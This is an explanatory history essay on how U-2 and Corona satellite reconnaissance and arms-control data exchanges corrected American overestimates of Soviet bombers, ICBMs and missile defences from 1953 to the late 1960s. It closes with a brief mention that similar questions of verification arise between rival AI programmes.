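# Satellite reconnaissance and arms-control data exchanges as correctives to threat inflation

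## Why rivals overestimate what they cannot see

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union gained two ways of checking what the other had built. One was satellite reconnaissance, which photographed a country's territory from orbit. The other was the arms-control data exchange, in which a treaty required each state to report regularly the numbers, types and locations of its own weapons. Before these existed, American intelligence officers had to infer the size of Soviet forces from fragmentary evidence. Twice in the 1950s their estimates were far too high, first for long-range bombers and then for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach one country from the other. Many Americans believed in the supposed Soviet missile lead, known as the "missile gap", from 1957 to 1961.

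Threat inflation is concern about a rival's forces or plans that exceeds what a disinterested reading of the evidence supports. An estimate can therefore be badly wrong without being inflated, if a reader with nothing at stake would have made the same mistake. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a study of the missile gap published by the CIA, Bird and Bird call the American estimates reasonable but erroneous, though they also list biased analysis among the causes. Both descriptions can be right, since they may apply to different estimates.

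Three things lead rivals to overestimate forces they cannot see. When evidence is missing, analysts assume the worst case they cannot rule out. Some organisations benefit when a threat looks large because their budgets depend on it; a chapter on threat inflation from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, traces the problem to policies that benefit a few organised interests while everyone else shares the cost. The rival may also bluff about its strength. Soviet secrecy reinforced all three. Foreigners could not travel in most of the country, and Soviet citizens who talked to them risked a visit from the secret police, which made it hard to check Soviet boasts or dismiss foreign suspicions.

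### Bombers and then missiles

The first overestimate was of Soviet bombers. In August 1953, the best pictures the United States had of the Soviet interior were taken by the German air force during the Second World War and reached only as far as the Urals, according to the CIA's (1992) history of its U-2 spy plane. That year an American attaché spotted a new Soviet jet bomber, which NATO named the Bison, at an airfield south of Moscow. At an air show in July 1955, the Soviets flew the same ten bombers over the reviewing stand six times, as Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog on nuclear policy, recounts, and the campaign for faster American production intensified. The US Air Force came to estimate that the Soviet Union had almost 100 Bisons. In July 1956, U-2s flying too high for Soviet fighters to reach photographed nine long-range bomber bases, and the interpreters found no Bisons at any of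 them. Because of those pictures, the White House refused Air Force requests for more B-52 bombers to "catch up".

The missile question took longer to settle. In March 1957, the American agencies described their positive intelligence on Soviet missiles as "minimal" in *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field*. On 26 August, the Soviet news agency TASS announced the successful test of an ICBM. The Soviets launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October and a much heavier satellite on 3 November. By December, the agencies had moved their estimated date for the first Soviet ICBM force from 1960–61 to between mid-1958 and mid-1959, as the CIA explained in *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957).

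*The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), a special National Intelligence Estimate, predicted that the Soviets would have up to ten prototype missiles at first, 100 missiles about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the start. (A National Intelligence Estimate, or NIE, is the agreed written judgement of the US intelligence agencies on a question, with dissents in footnotes.) The agencies had no direct evidence that the Soviets were preparing to build ICBMs in quantity, so they asked whether Soviet industry could do it. They assumed 500 missiles spread over 50 launching sites, figures they had "selected arbitrarily", and estimated that the programme would require production rising over 10 to 14 months to a peak of about 40 missiles a month, some 28,000 men to crew the sites, and between $2.2 billion and $3.5 billion, depending mainly on how much blast the sites had to withstand.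 They concluded that the Soviet economy could manage that, but wrote that they had no evidence that Moscow planned to build 500 missiles.

That admission came on page 22. The agencies also circulated the conclusions without the discussion behind them. An official who received only the conclusions read that the Soviet Union would seek a "substantial" ICBM capability as rapidly as possible, with a footnote that arbitrarily defined "substantial" as 500 missiles. A calculation of what a rival could build thus easily turned into a forecast of what it would build. In August 1958 the agencies repeated the figures of 100 and 500 in *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, moved the start to 1959, and warned in another footnote that the numbers were not estimates of probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles. In 1959 the Secretary of Defense, Neil McElroy, told Congress that the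 Soviets could soon have a three-to-one superiority in missiles.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, tried to encourage such overestimates. On 5 February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised the mass production of ICBMs. *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history by Parkinson and Potter, records that CIA analysts had found only limited new evidence that winter, yet two of them had accepted mass production as fact by June. They had some reason to believe him, because earlier Soviet announcements about missiles had generally matched real performance, as the drafters of the 1957 estimate had noted. It was not until 1961 that Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told his handlers that the great ICBM programme Khrushchev had boasted of was practically non-existent.

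The Americans could detect Soviet test launches, and this evidence lowered their estimates a little. A panel of missile experts that advised the CIA had expected 30 or 40 launches by the summer of 1959, but there had been 25 when it met that August. The panel concluded that the Soviet pace was "deliberate", and the agencies stopped referring to a crash programme. Even so, in February 1960 they predicted in *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. (A launcher is the silo, pad, vehicle or submarine tube from which a missile is fired.) According to Parkinson and Potter, the low figure assumed the output of one factory and the high figure the output of two.

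By August 1960 the agencies could not agree on a number. *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* outlined three possible Soviet programmes, A, B and C, and each agency said which it believed. The State Department's intelligence chief and two Pentagon officials chose an estimate between A and B. The document contained 36 dissenting footnotes.

| Who estimated, and when | Soviet ICBM launchers, mid-1961 | Soviet ICBM launchers, mid-1963 |
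|---|---|---|
| Agreed range, February 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| Air Force dissent, February 1960 | 185 | 640 |
| Army and Navy (programme C), August 1960 | about 50 | 200 |
| Director of the CIA (programme A), August 1960 | between 50 and 200 | 400 |
| Air Force (programme B), August 1960 | about 200 | 700 |
| Actual number, from later analysis | 4 | 91 |

Bird and Bird blame the worst exaggerations on the service most likely to benefit from them, and the Air Force figures fit that account. But the State Department, which had no missiles to buy, also produced high estimates. The Army and the Navy, whose estimates Bird and Bird call very conservative, still overshot more than tenfold for mid-1961. Self-interest therefore explains the differences between the agencies' estimates better than it explains the error they shared. Missing evidence seems a better explanation for that error. Analysts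 kept seeing tests of the first Soviet ICBM and assumed that the Soviets would deploy it widely. They had no way of learning that Moscow had decided to field only a handful of these missiles, which were huge and awkward to fuel.

The agencies' shared mistake looks more like threat inflation in 1960 than in 1957. In December 1957 they had two probable ICBM tests, two satellite launches and very little else on the ICBM itself, and they labelled their assumptions, though not until page 22. By the summer of 1960 they had been looking hard for two years. A working group had reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites that spring and confirmed only the test range; it rated four others "possible" and none "probable". Roland Inlow, the CIA analyst who led much of the missile work, estimated that building a 500-missile force on the predicted schedule would take up to 500,000 construction workers, and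 nobody had seen signs of them. The Army's intelligence chief objected in a footnote that his colleagues were discarding this negative evidence and that the result was "unrealistic over-estimation". They could reasonably reply that U-2s had never covered large parts of the country, so the missiles might be there. Nobody could rule that out without photographing every place the missiles could be.

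By the Army's argument, the 1960 figures look inflated in a way that the 1957 figures do not, because a disinterested reader lowers an estimate when a long search finds nothing, even if the search is incomplete. How far to lower it was a matter of judgement, and the Army itself went no lower than 50. The agencies did not lower their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers until September 1961, in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), after satellite photographs had arrived.

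### From a high estimate to a weapons order

Overestimates matter because they create race pressure, the push to arm more, or faster, that comes from what a state believes its rival has or will soon have. The underlying theory is the security dilemma, which Robert Jervis described in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) as the tendency of policies that make one state more secure to make others less so. A government may buy missiles purely so that it can strike back after an attack. Its neighbour sees the missiles but not the motive, and buys some too. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later commentary on Jervis's article, credits him with explaining how states whose basic goals are compatible can still end up in competition and even at war. Jervis called this the spiral model. It can occur even if neither state is aggressive, though it doesn't assume that both are peaceful.

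According to the February 1960 estimate, 400 to 500 Soviet ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961 would give Moscow a very high assurance of severely damaging the bases of the American bomber force. A planner who takes such a figure seriously can work out how many of his own bombers would survive, compare that with how many he needs for retaliation, and request new aircraft, new missiles or hardened silos to make up the difference.

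The calculation was also circular. The drafters inferred Soviet goals partly from the number of American targets that Soviet planners would want to hit, and they expected the hardened American missile sites due after 1961 to raise that number steeply. An American order for missile sites could therefore raise the next American estimate of Soviet forces before the Soviets had built anything. The drafters also recognised the reverse effect, and doubted that there would be a Soviet crash programme partly because it would tend to provoke American countermeasures. By August 1960 the agencies had decided that the calculation was too sensitive to its assumptions to be a reliable guide to Soviet goals.

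Bird and Bird report that after the Soviet successes of 1957 the United States began or accelerated about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once. Some of this would have happened even with perfect information, because the Soviets did have a working ICBM. But without photographs like those of July 1956, Eisenhower's officials were in a much weaker position to argue against people who wanted more. When Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, brought lower figures to the Senate in January 1960, senators pressed him on why the agencies had switched from estimating what the Soviets could build to estimating what they probably intended to build. The question was fair, because intentions are harder to observe than factories and Dulles could not show anyone an empty launch site.

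### Four ways of seeing

A state can learn about a rival's weapons in four ways, which differ in how far the rival goes along with it.

The U-2 flights were spying, which the watched state tries to stop. One of their two weaknesses was that the Soviets could interrupt them. Soviet radar tracked the U-2 from its first missions, and Moscow protested within a week. President Eisenhower, who remarked that America's own reaction to such flights "would be drastic", called them off. He allowed some to resume in 1957, but Bird and Bird count a halt of sixteen months at the height of the missile controversy. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 whose planned route included a suspected ICBM complex at Plesetsk, which ended the flights over the Soviet Union. The estimate with 36 dissents followed three months later.

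The second weakness was that the government could not show its evidence. When the CIA issued lower figures for Soviet bombers in November 1956 without naming the source, some members of Congress, who had never heard of the U-2, suspected the White House of understating the numbers to save money. Even inside the CIA, many analysts lacked clearance to see the photographs. The U-2 corrected the president's view of the bomber gap almost at once but had much less effect on the public debate.

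Tolerated observation begins when a state knows it is being watched and chooses not to interfere. It has not promised to reveal anything and may still hide what it can under a roof. With declared data, a state hands over figures about its own forces, including facts that no camera could pick up, such as which units hold which missiles. The state may lie, so the recipient needs an independent way to check. Access by consent lets the other side's inspectors or aircraft in to look for themselves under agreed rules. This can catch a false declaration, but it can also expose secrets unrelated to the agreement. Accepted transparency means all observation that the watched state has agreed to or knowingly leaves undisturbed, which includes everything here except spying.

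The refused B-52s are one clear case in which seeing more of a rival led a state to arm less, but the pictures happened to show a weak rival, and pictures of a strong one might have had the opposite effect. It is also unclear whether the rival's consent adds anything. If the U-2 could disprove the bomber gap without Soviet consent, a government might reasonably prefer better spy cameras to years of bargaining over inspections. The case for consent has to rest on the weaknesses of 1950s spying, which was easy to interrupt and hard to cite in public and which left Khrushchev free to keep bluffing. The same uncertainties about observation and consent now apply to states with competing programmes in artificial intelligence, where much of what a rival would want to know is inside a computer.

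## How Corona photographs replaced guesswork about Soviet missiles

In July 1960, two months after the Soviets shot down a U-2, CIA analysts worked out how much of the Soviet Union they had seen since the start of 1959. U-2 photographs covered about 7.5 per cent of the land. Because the first Soviet ICBM depended heavily on railways, the analysts also worked out that the U-2 had covered 11.5 per cent of railway routes. Observations by train travellers added at most another 7 per cent. Travellers had ridden along roughly 35 per cent of the network, and the analysts assumed that a passenger usefully observed a fifth of what went past, allowing for darkness, trees, snow and harassment by security men.

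Their memorandum appears in a volume of records that the CIA (1995) published on Corona, the first American photographic satellite. The volume also contains a list, dated 18 August 1960, of the 32 places that the reconnaissance planners most wanted to see. Many were stretches of railway where ICBMs might be. The planners' chairman, James Reber, noted that most entries were chosen through "deductive reasoning", with little firm evidence. Also on 18 August, a Corona satellite began a mission that photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined.

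### From orbit to the photo-interpreters

The CIA and the Air Force had started Corona early in 1958 as a stopgap, splitting it off from a larger Air Force satellite project that was running late. They publicly presented it as Discoverer, a series of scientific satellites. A Thor missile lifted each satellite from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, and an upper stage called Agena pushed it south into a near-polar orbit. The Earth turned underneath, so each pass crossed a different strip of the Soviet Union.

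The camera's panoramic lens swept across the direction of flight, exposing a long strip of film with each sweep. The satellite passed over the ground at about five miles a second, fast enough to blur any picture, so a mechanism had to compensate for the movement. The timing of the sweeps also had to match the satellite's speed and height to avoid gaps between the strips. On the early cameras, engineers fixed these settings before launch and relied on the satellite reaching its planned orbit.

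The satellite returned its pictures on film rather than transmitting them. The exposed film wound into a capsule, and at the end of the mission the Agena tilted 60 degrees nose-down and released it. The capsule spun to stay steady while a retro-rocket slowed it, then fell through the atmosphere behind a heat shield and opened a parachute near Hawaii. An Air Force plane trailing a hook flew over the top of the parachute, caught it, and winched the capsule aboard. A release one second early or late could move the landing point by five miles. If the plane missed, the capsule floated until sea water dissolved a salt plug and it sank, so that nobody else could pick it up.

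From February 1959 to June 1960, the programme launched twelve satellites, eight of them with cameras, and recovered no film. The film tore in the vacuum until Eastman Kodak replaced its acetate base with polyester. The rockets that spun the capsule tended to explode, so engineers replaced them with cold-gas jets. On 19 August 1960, Captain Harold Mitchell caught the first capsule of film at about 8,500 feet, on his third pass. President Eisenhower and Allen Dulles viewed the photographs six days later.

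For each object they recognised, the interpreters recorded its coordinates, the frame and a code for cloud cover. They estimated the resolution of the August film at 20 to 30 feet, although the CIA volume elsewhere gives a nominal 40 feet for that camera. The U-2's pictures were much sharper, but the satellite had photographed more than a million square miles in about a day.

By early August 1961, 17 Corona satellites had carried cameras and four had returned usable pictures. Those four missions covered some 13 million square miles, including land outside the Soviet Union.

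| Launch | How the film came back | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August 1960 | Caught in the air the next day | 64 airfields and 26 new anti-aircraft missile sites, but no direct evidence of deployed ICBMs |
| December 1960 | Caught in the air after three days in orbit | The first satellite pictures of Plesetsk |
| 16 June 1961 | Plane missed; recovered from the sea | An ICBM complex near Yurya |
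| 7 July 1961 | Caught in the air, with about a quarter of the film unexposed | Together with the June film, two ICBM complexes by early September |

The resolution changed little over these missions because the second camera model was almost the same as the first. A better camera flew on 30 August 1961, and its designers hoped it would halve the size of the smallest visible detail.

The film reached the interpreters quickly, but the intelligence agencies took much longer to agree on an estimate. The satellite that photographed Yurya lifted off on 16 June, the interpreters reported on the site in July, and the agencies issued their new estimate on 21 September, 97 days after the launch.

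### Recognising a missile site by its layout

At a resolution of 20 to 30 feet, an interpreter could make out a launch pad, a road or a large building, but had little hope of identifying a missile. Interpreters therefore needed to know what a missile site looked like from above. The Soviets had already built several examples at Tyuratam, their test range in Kazakhstan, which the Americans knew well. Stoertz's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* reproduces a February 1961 briefing note in which Sherman Kent, the CIA's chief estimator, named monitoring of the test firings and photographs of the range as two critical sources of hard evidence on the Soviet ICBM.

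Tyuratam had two kinds of launch area. Areas A and B had massive pads, and trains brought the missile to them. Area C was newer and simpler. The missile reached its two pads by road, and some of the support equipment was mounted on vans. Photo interpreters call such a set of recognisable features a signature.

The June 1961 film showed a site near Yurya, in a forest several hundred miles north-east of Moscow, with the same signature as Area C at Tyuratam. The National Photographic Interpretation Center (NPIC), which examined film for all the American agencies, described it as the first deployed Soviet ICBM complex anyone had observed. It had four launch areas served by road, each with two pads (NPIC, 1961), and at least three anti-aircraft missile sites defended it. Interpreters could recognise the complex because they had already seen Area C, and the resemblance confirmed that Area C was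 the prototype for sites in the field. They also expected to find anti-aircraft missiles at other ICBM complexes, which gave them another feature to look for.

By September analysts had identified two more complexes with similar pads, at Yoshkar-Ola and at Verkhnyaya Salda in the Urals. There may have been a fourth near Kostroma, where they could see a new clearing the right size for a pair of pads.

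Plesetsk was harder to identify. The agencies had suspected it for years and believed it had rail-served pads for the first Soviet ICBM. The photographs showed anti-aircraft sites, very large support areas and what looked like housing for 5,000 to 15,000 people, but no launch pads. Most of the agencies guessed that there were two launchers, or perhaps four or more, while the Navy thought the evidence as a whole pointed against there being any. According to Parkinson and Potter, the agencies firmly identified the site only from a satellite mission in 1962. In October that year the CIA (1962) sorted Soviet ICBM sites into four types, and Plesetsk was the only place in the field with the single rail-served pad of Area A. By 1964 interpreters had found most of the known types of Soviet ICBM launcher there (NPIC, 1964). No other site had such a mix, which may help explain why the photographs of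 Plesetsk had been so difficult to interpret.

Once interpreters could recognise a missile site, they could also use photographs to rule out suspected ones. The agencies reviewed their list of suspected areas and found that many had contained no ICBM complex in the summer of 1961. Four remained under active suspicion because nobody had good recent pictures of them. The Army had argued a year earlier that its colleagues were ignoring negative evidence, but too little of the country had been searched by then to persuade them.

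There was some reason to trust the method. Of the five confirmed or possible complexes, the agencies had already suspected Yurya, Plesetsk and Verkhnyaya Salda, but not Yoshkar-Ola or Kostroma. If interpreters had only been finding what they expected in blurred pictures of forest, they probably would not have found those two.

### The estimate of September 1961

The CIA's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) cut the estimated Soviet force to between 10 and 25 ICBM launchers. It replaced an estimate issued fifteen weeks earlier, on 7 June, in which most of the agencies had agreed on 50 to 100 launchers for mid-1961.

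The low end of the new range assumed a few launchers at Tyuratam and at one complex in the field, perhaps Plesetsk. The high end allowed for a few more working complexes in places that the satellites had not photographed well. The drafters thought they had good coverage of about half of the Soviet railway network and useful coverage of more than half of the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be. These figures included information from other sources, so they are not directly comparable with the 11.5 per cent of the railways that the U-2 had photographed, but the improvement was large. The drafters considered it extremely unlikely that any area the satellites had photographed well contained an undiscovered complex.

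Even the low figure was more than double the four launchers the Soviets had, but the estimate was now off by only 6 to 21 launchers.

The estimate's figure of 10 to 25 did not include Yurya, which had eight launchers in various stages of construction. The estimate concluded from the dimensions of the equipment at Tyuratam that pads of this type were meant for a new, smaller missile still in testing. Such a complex could contribute little until that missile was ready, probably in the second half of 1962. The estimate inferred that in about 1958 the Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few of the first, cumbersome ICBMs and to press on with a replacement. This explained why the Soviets had kept testing a missile that they hardly deployed.

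The same film supported a high estimate of Soviet missiles with ranges of 700 and 1,100 nautical miles, which could reach Europe but not the United States. In June the agencies had estimated that the Soviets had about 250 to 300 launchers for these missiles, and the September figure was essentially the same. Interpreters had identified about 50 sites with some 200 pads, in a belt from the Baltic to the southern Ukraine. The sites came in pairs, so when cloud hid one site of a pair, the interpreters were virtually certain it was there, and they added about ten sites on this basis. Other evidence suggested still more, for a total of about 75 sites and 300 pads in the western belt, finished or under construction. The drafters judged that 200 to 250 of these launchers were operational, and added about 50 further east and south on weaker evidence.

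The figure of 250 to 300 was therefore an estimate built on a large count, and the photographs did not establish which sites were ready to fire. They did show that these missiles used fixed sites, whereas the agencies had believed they moved with mobile units. They also suggested that the Soviets wanted more of these missiles than the Americans had supposed. Unlike the ICBM figures, these findings were not evidence that Moscow was weak.

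The agencies also changed how they presented their evidence. In 1957 many officials had received the conclusions about Soviet missiles without the reasoning behind them. This time they issued the whole paper at the high classification needed to discuss satellite pictures, so that readers could judge "the quantity and quality of information" for themselves. However, that classification meant far fewer people were allowed to read it.

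### Why the Air Force disagreed

The Air Force's intelligence chief rejected the new range. He estimated that the Soviets had about 50 working launchers in mid-1961 and would have about 100 a year later and 250 by mid-1963. He gave four reasons, one of which is still classified. The other three were that the Soviets were still firing the first ICBM, that they could adapt pads of the Area C type to launch it, and that their "current aggressive foreign policy" indicated a substantial force.

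The point about the pads was the strongest. If the old missile could use the new sites, Yurya and similar sites would be dangerous as soon as they were built, even before the new missile was ready. The other agencies agreed that this was technically possible. But the Soviets would have had to redesign much of the equipment for checking, lifting and fuelling the missile. The drafters thought this worth doing only if Moscow had foreseen a long delay well in advance, and they had no sign that it had.

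The continued firings were weaker evidence, because an army may keep firing a missile to train the crews of a small force. The argument from foreign policy was weaker still, because Khrushchev had been boasting of missiles he did not have in order to make an aggressive policy credible. Anyone who treated that policy as evidence of the missiles was believing his bluff.

The Air Force figure of 50 launchers implied about six finished complexes at eight launchers each, but the most advanced complex anyone had found was still under construction. The Air Force could answer that large areas remained unphotographed and that complexes might hold more than eight launchers, and in September 1961 nobody could prove it wrong. The photographs did not bring the Air Force into agreement with everyone else, but its estimate fell by more than half over the summer, from at least 120 launchers in June.

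### Forecasting from construction sites

The agencies predicted 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963. They based this forecast on the complexes under construction, whereas the forecasts of the 1950s had started from what Soviet factories could produce. The drafters assumed that each complex would have eight launchers, as at Yurya.

In the low case, the Soviets had 10 launchers already, six complexes under construction, and two more that they would begin by the end of 1961:

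10 + (6 + 2) × 8 = 74

In the high case, they had 25 launchers, eight complexes under construction and four more to come:

25 + (8 + 4) × 8 = 121

The estimate could include only complexes that the Soviets had time to finish by mid-1963. The drafters concluded from the state of construction at Yurya that work there had begun in the autumn of 1959 and would finish early in 1962, a construction time of at least two years. The high case required the Soviets to cut this to about 18 months, because only then could a complex begun at the end of 1961 be ready by mid-1963.

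Some guesswork remained. Interpreters had confirmed only three complexes under construction, so even the low estimate depended on others that nobody had yet found. The drafters also still believed, for reasons unrelated to the new photographs, that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBM launchers as soon as practicable. They declined to give any figure for after mid-1963.

The actual force of 91 launchers fell well within the range. The Air Force figure of 250 was nearly three times the actual number. The agencies made one mistake in the other direction, expecting no substantial increase before the second half of 1962, although they allowed that the new missile might be ready sooner. Parkinson and Potter record that the Soviet force had already grown to 38 launchers by the middle of that year.

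More satellite photographs soon made the forecast easier to check. NPIC's *Current Summary of Soviet ICBM Launch Areas Identified on KEYHOLE Photography* (1962) listed 56 launch areas at 16 locations, with at least 98 pads, as of 1 July 1962. ("Keyhole" was the codeword for satellite photography.) Many of the pads were evidently not yet in service, but interpreters had now seen roughly as many as the Soviets would have working a year later.

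### How much Corona explains

CIA historians mostly credit technology with disproving the missile gap. Bird and Bird attribute the breakthroughs to the U-2 and Corona, at a time when the United States had few well-placed human sources in the Soviet Union. David (2016) also concludes in *Soviet Missile and Space Programs in the President's Daily Brief* that human sources contributed only modestly to American knowledge of Soviet missiles. Parkinson and Potter divide the credit more evenly among Corona, evidence from the Tyuratam range, and the spy Oleg Penkovsky.

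In October 1960 a new type of ICBM exploded on the range at Tyuratam. Moscow announced that the commander of its missile forces, Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, had died in an air crash, but CIA analysts noticed an unusual number of flights into Tyuratam and a three-month halt in testing. Clandestine sources later reported hundreds of dead and injured. When launches resumed in February and March 1961, the data confirmed that the Soviets had a second-generation missile, which gave the analysts a reason to doubt that the Soviets would deploy the first-generation missile widely.

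Penkovsky first met his American and British handlers in person in April 1961, and on 16 May the CIA circulated his claim that the missile gap was a hoax. He also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles, because the whole economy served one party. His report was consistent with the tests of the new missile, but it rested on his word alone. It led Roland Inlow of the CIA to recognise that the evidence for a large Soviet programme "really hadn't been much". He and his colleagues began to take the idea of a small force seriously, though they did not yet adopt it.

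By 7 June 1961, when the agencies agreed on 50 to 100 launchers, they already had Penkovsky's report, the data on the new missile and the December pictures of Plesetsk. In that estimate, the CIA (1961) still described indirect evidence and insights from Soviet military thinking as playing a much larger role for missiles than for bombers. After the June and July film came back, a panel of outside experts reviewed the evidence in early September and concluded that the Soviets had no more than 25 operational pads. The agencies issued their own estimate within weeks. More test data and other evidence also arrived that summer, but the film provided the first positive identification of ICBM complexes in the field and is the most likely reason the estimate fell so far.

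Some Americans had reached roughly the right answer before Corona photographs confirmed it. A U.S. Department of Defense history records that an inter-agency group chaired by an Army major, James Clark, concluded in April 1960 that Tyuratam was the only operational Soviet ICBM site. Clark briefed Dulles, and in response the agencies set up a bigger group to examine every site the Air Force suspected. In the June 1961 estimate, issued nine days before the launch of the satellite that found Yurya, the Army and the Navy put the Soviet force at "a few" launchers. They could not prove it, and the Air Force could always point to places where nobody had looked. Corona's main contribution was to reduce the number of those places until most of the agencies gave up the higher figures.

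Corona was less useful for explaining why the force was small. A picture of empty forest does not show whether a country is behind schedule, has changed its plans or never meant to build there. The agencies inferred largely from missile tests that the Soviets had decided to wait for a better missile, and a clandestine source supported this conclusion by reporting that Soviet leaders wanted an ICBM with a less bulky fuel. Penkovsky's most distinctive contribution was about 5,000 pages of Russian documents, including a top-secret bulletin of the Soviet missile forces, from which analysts learned how missile units were organised and what they did at each level of readiness.

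### Searching and looking closely

Corona flew until May 1972, with steadily better cameras. In 1962 it gained a pair of cameras, one pointing slightly forward and the other slightly back, which gave interpreters a three-dimensional view. Nine of its 11 search missions in 1963 returned film, with a best resolution of ten feet, according to David. Those missions monitored 18 known ICBM complexes and found one more. By 1968 American analysts could report without qualification that the Soviets had established no new ICBM complexes in the past year, because they were confident that Corona would have photographed any.

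Corona remained a satellite for searching large areas. For close looks, the United States built Gambit, which flew in two versions from 1963 to 1984. The first version had a best resolution of two feet, sharp enough to show technical details that Corona could not. Hexagon took over the broad searches in 1971 and also flew until 1984. In early 1966, an American satellite passing over Yurya photographed several of the new missiles lying in the open, on their way to or from the pads. According to The Space Review's *Unleashing hell*, the pictures were sharp enough for experts to measure the missiles.

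## What the photographs could not settle

By the mid-1960s American photo interpreters could count Soviet launch pads and sometimes measure a missile. President Lyndon Johnson said in 1967 that the satellites had shown "we were harboring fears we didn't need to harbor". That year his defence officials were planning against a Soviet missile system that satellites had been photographing since 1964, but the intelligence agencies still could not agree on its purpose.

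### The sites near Tallinn

In July 1964 a Corona satellite returned film of two missile sites under construction, laid out in a pattern that interpreters had never seen. One was near Tallinn, in Soviet Estonia, and the other near Cherepovets, between Leningrad and Moscow. Within four days the Americans had worked out that the Tallinn site had five batteries of six launch positions each. A Gambit satellite took sharper photographs of both sites in August, but interpreters could find no missiles in them.

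The sites could have been built to shoot down either aircraft or missile warheads. The difference mattered because the United States relied on being able to retaliate after a Soviet attack, and a large enough anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system might stop the retaliation. Determining the sites' purpose required knowing how fast their missiles accelerated, how high they flew and what their radar could track, and photographs of a building site could not show any of these.

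The analysts therefore argued from indirect clues, which The Space Review's *An enigma behind the curtain* traces year by year. In 1964 the clues suggested missile defence. The Americans knew that the Soviets were working on it, and the sites seemed to form a barrier along the routes that American missiles and bombers would fly. The agencies unanimously called any firm judgement premature. In February 1966 analysts found a missile at what seemed to be a prototype site on the Soviet test range for missile defence. The missile had a cluster of boosters and apparently no wings, which suggested that it was very fast and did not need to manoeuvre in the atmosphere.

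In August 1967 the CIA withdrew that reading. The missile that had looked wingless was the same as a winged one that analysts had seen since. The different camera angle and a shadow had misled them. The CIA also noted that the radars resembled those of older anti-aircraft systems, and that nobody had seen storage facilities for the nuclear warheads that most analysts thought an ABM would need. It concluded that the system was for use against aircraft and cruise missiles.

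Four agencies added footnotes to the joint estimate that November. The Defense Intelligence Agency thought an ABM role unlikely but considered the system a danger because nobody could rule it out. The Army thought sites supported by the large Soviet tracking radars could intercept warheads. The Air Force thought the missile could defend a wide area even without those radars, partly because the Americans had not identified some Soviet radar signals. The Navy dismissed the idea of an ABM role in one sentence.

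A CIA officer who analysed these footnotes attributed them largely to each service's interests. The Army would have run any American ABM system, and the Air Force would have had to get its missiles past a Soviet one. This explanation is plausible but fits the Navy less well. The Navy was due to get a new submarine missile, Poseidon, partly because of the same threat, yet it called the threat negligible. According to The Space Review, this was because the Soviet sites faced the American Midwest and did not cover the waters where the Navy's submarines patrolled.

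The Army and the Air Force weakened their objections over the next few years and had dropped them by 1971. The Soviets later exported the missile, which NATO called the SA-5, to Libya, Syria and other countries, and it became clear that the system could not intercept ballistic missiles. They may have designed it to shoot down fast, high-flying bombers such as the B-70, which the United States had since cancelled.

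### The case for more warheads

By the time the dispute ended, the United States had already acted on the more alarming interpretation. The surest way to defeat an ABM system is to send more warheads than it has interceptors. If the Soviets had 100 interceptors around Moscow, the United States could send 150 warheads and expect at least 50 to get through. Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which put several warheads on one missile and aim each at its own target, made this affordable.

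The system the Soviets were building around Moscow did not require so many warheads. It was designed for only 128 interceptors, and the Soviets eventually installed 64. By 1966 the United States had more than 1,400 long-range missiles on land and at sea. Tallinn was more worrying because the Soviets built sites of that type at over 100 places, each with 18 to 30 launchers. With a few thousand launchers, even a slight ability to stop warheads might have mattered. In 1968 a hawkish Senate subcommittee concluded that the United States could defeat the Moscow system without MIRVs, but urged buying them because of the uncertainty about Tallinn.

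It is hard to say how much Tallinn influenced the decision to deploy MIRVs. The Pentagon made that decision in November 1964, only four months after the first photographs and a few weeks before the agencies issued their first joint view of the sites. The Space Review credits the discovery with winning over a reluctant military. But the Moscow system was also under construction by then, and planners could have wanted insurance against Soviet missile defences in general. Doubt about Tallinn later helped to justify the programme. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, acknowledged uncertainty about both systems and said that the United States had to plan as though the Soviets would have some sort of ABM system around their major cities by the early 1970s.

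The first reactions were hardly threat inflation, since in 1964 even an impartial observer could not have told what the sites were for. The Air Force's position in 1967 is harder to defend, because by then it rested partly on radar signals that nobody had identified.

### Forecasts that were too low

While several agencies were overestimating Soviet missile defences, all of them were underestimating how many ICBMs the Soviets would build. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* compares the agencies' forecasts with the force the Soviets later had.

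| Date of estimate | Forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–800 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

Even the Air Force, in its 1964 dissent, forecast no more than 900 launchers for mid-1970. The agencies counted existing launchers accurately throughout but misjudged what Soviet leaders wanted. The drafters reasoned that a few hundred well-protected missiles would give Moscow "a satisfactory deterrent", and in 1964 they wrote that they did not expect Moscow to try to match the United States. Garthoff finds this hard to understand, because the United States also wanted mainly to deter and had chosen to build more than 1,000 missiles. By late 1968, according to David, the Soviets had 896 ICBMs to the Americans' 1,054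 and were still digging silos, while the Americans had stopped.

The agencies had made a similar mistake about the shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe. In September 1961, despite having good photographs of the sites, they expected the force to level off at 350 to 450 launchers, but it reached 709. Garthoff blames the American habit of treating Europe as a secondary theatre, though it was not secondary to the Soviets.

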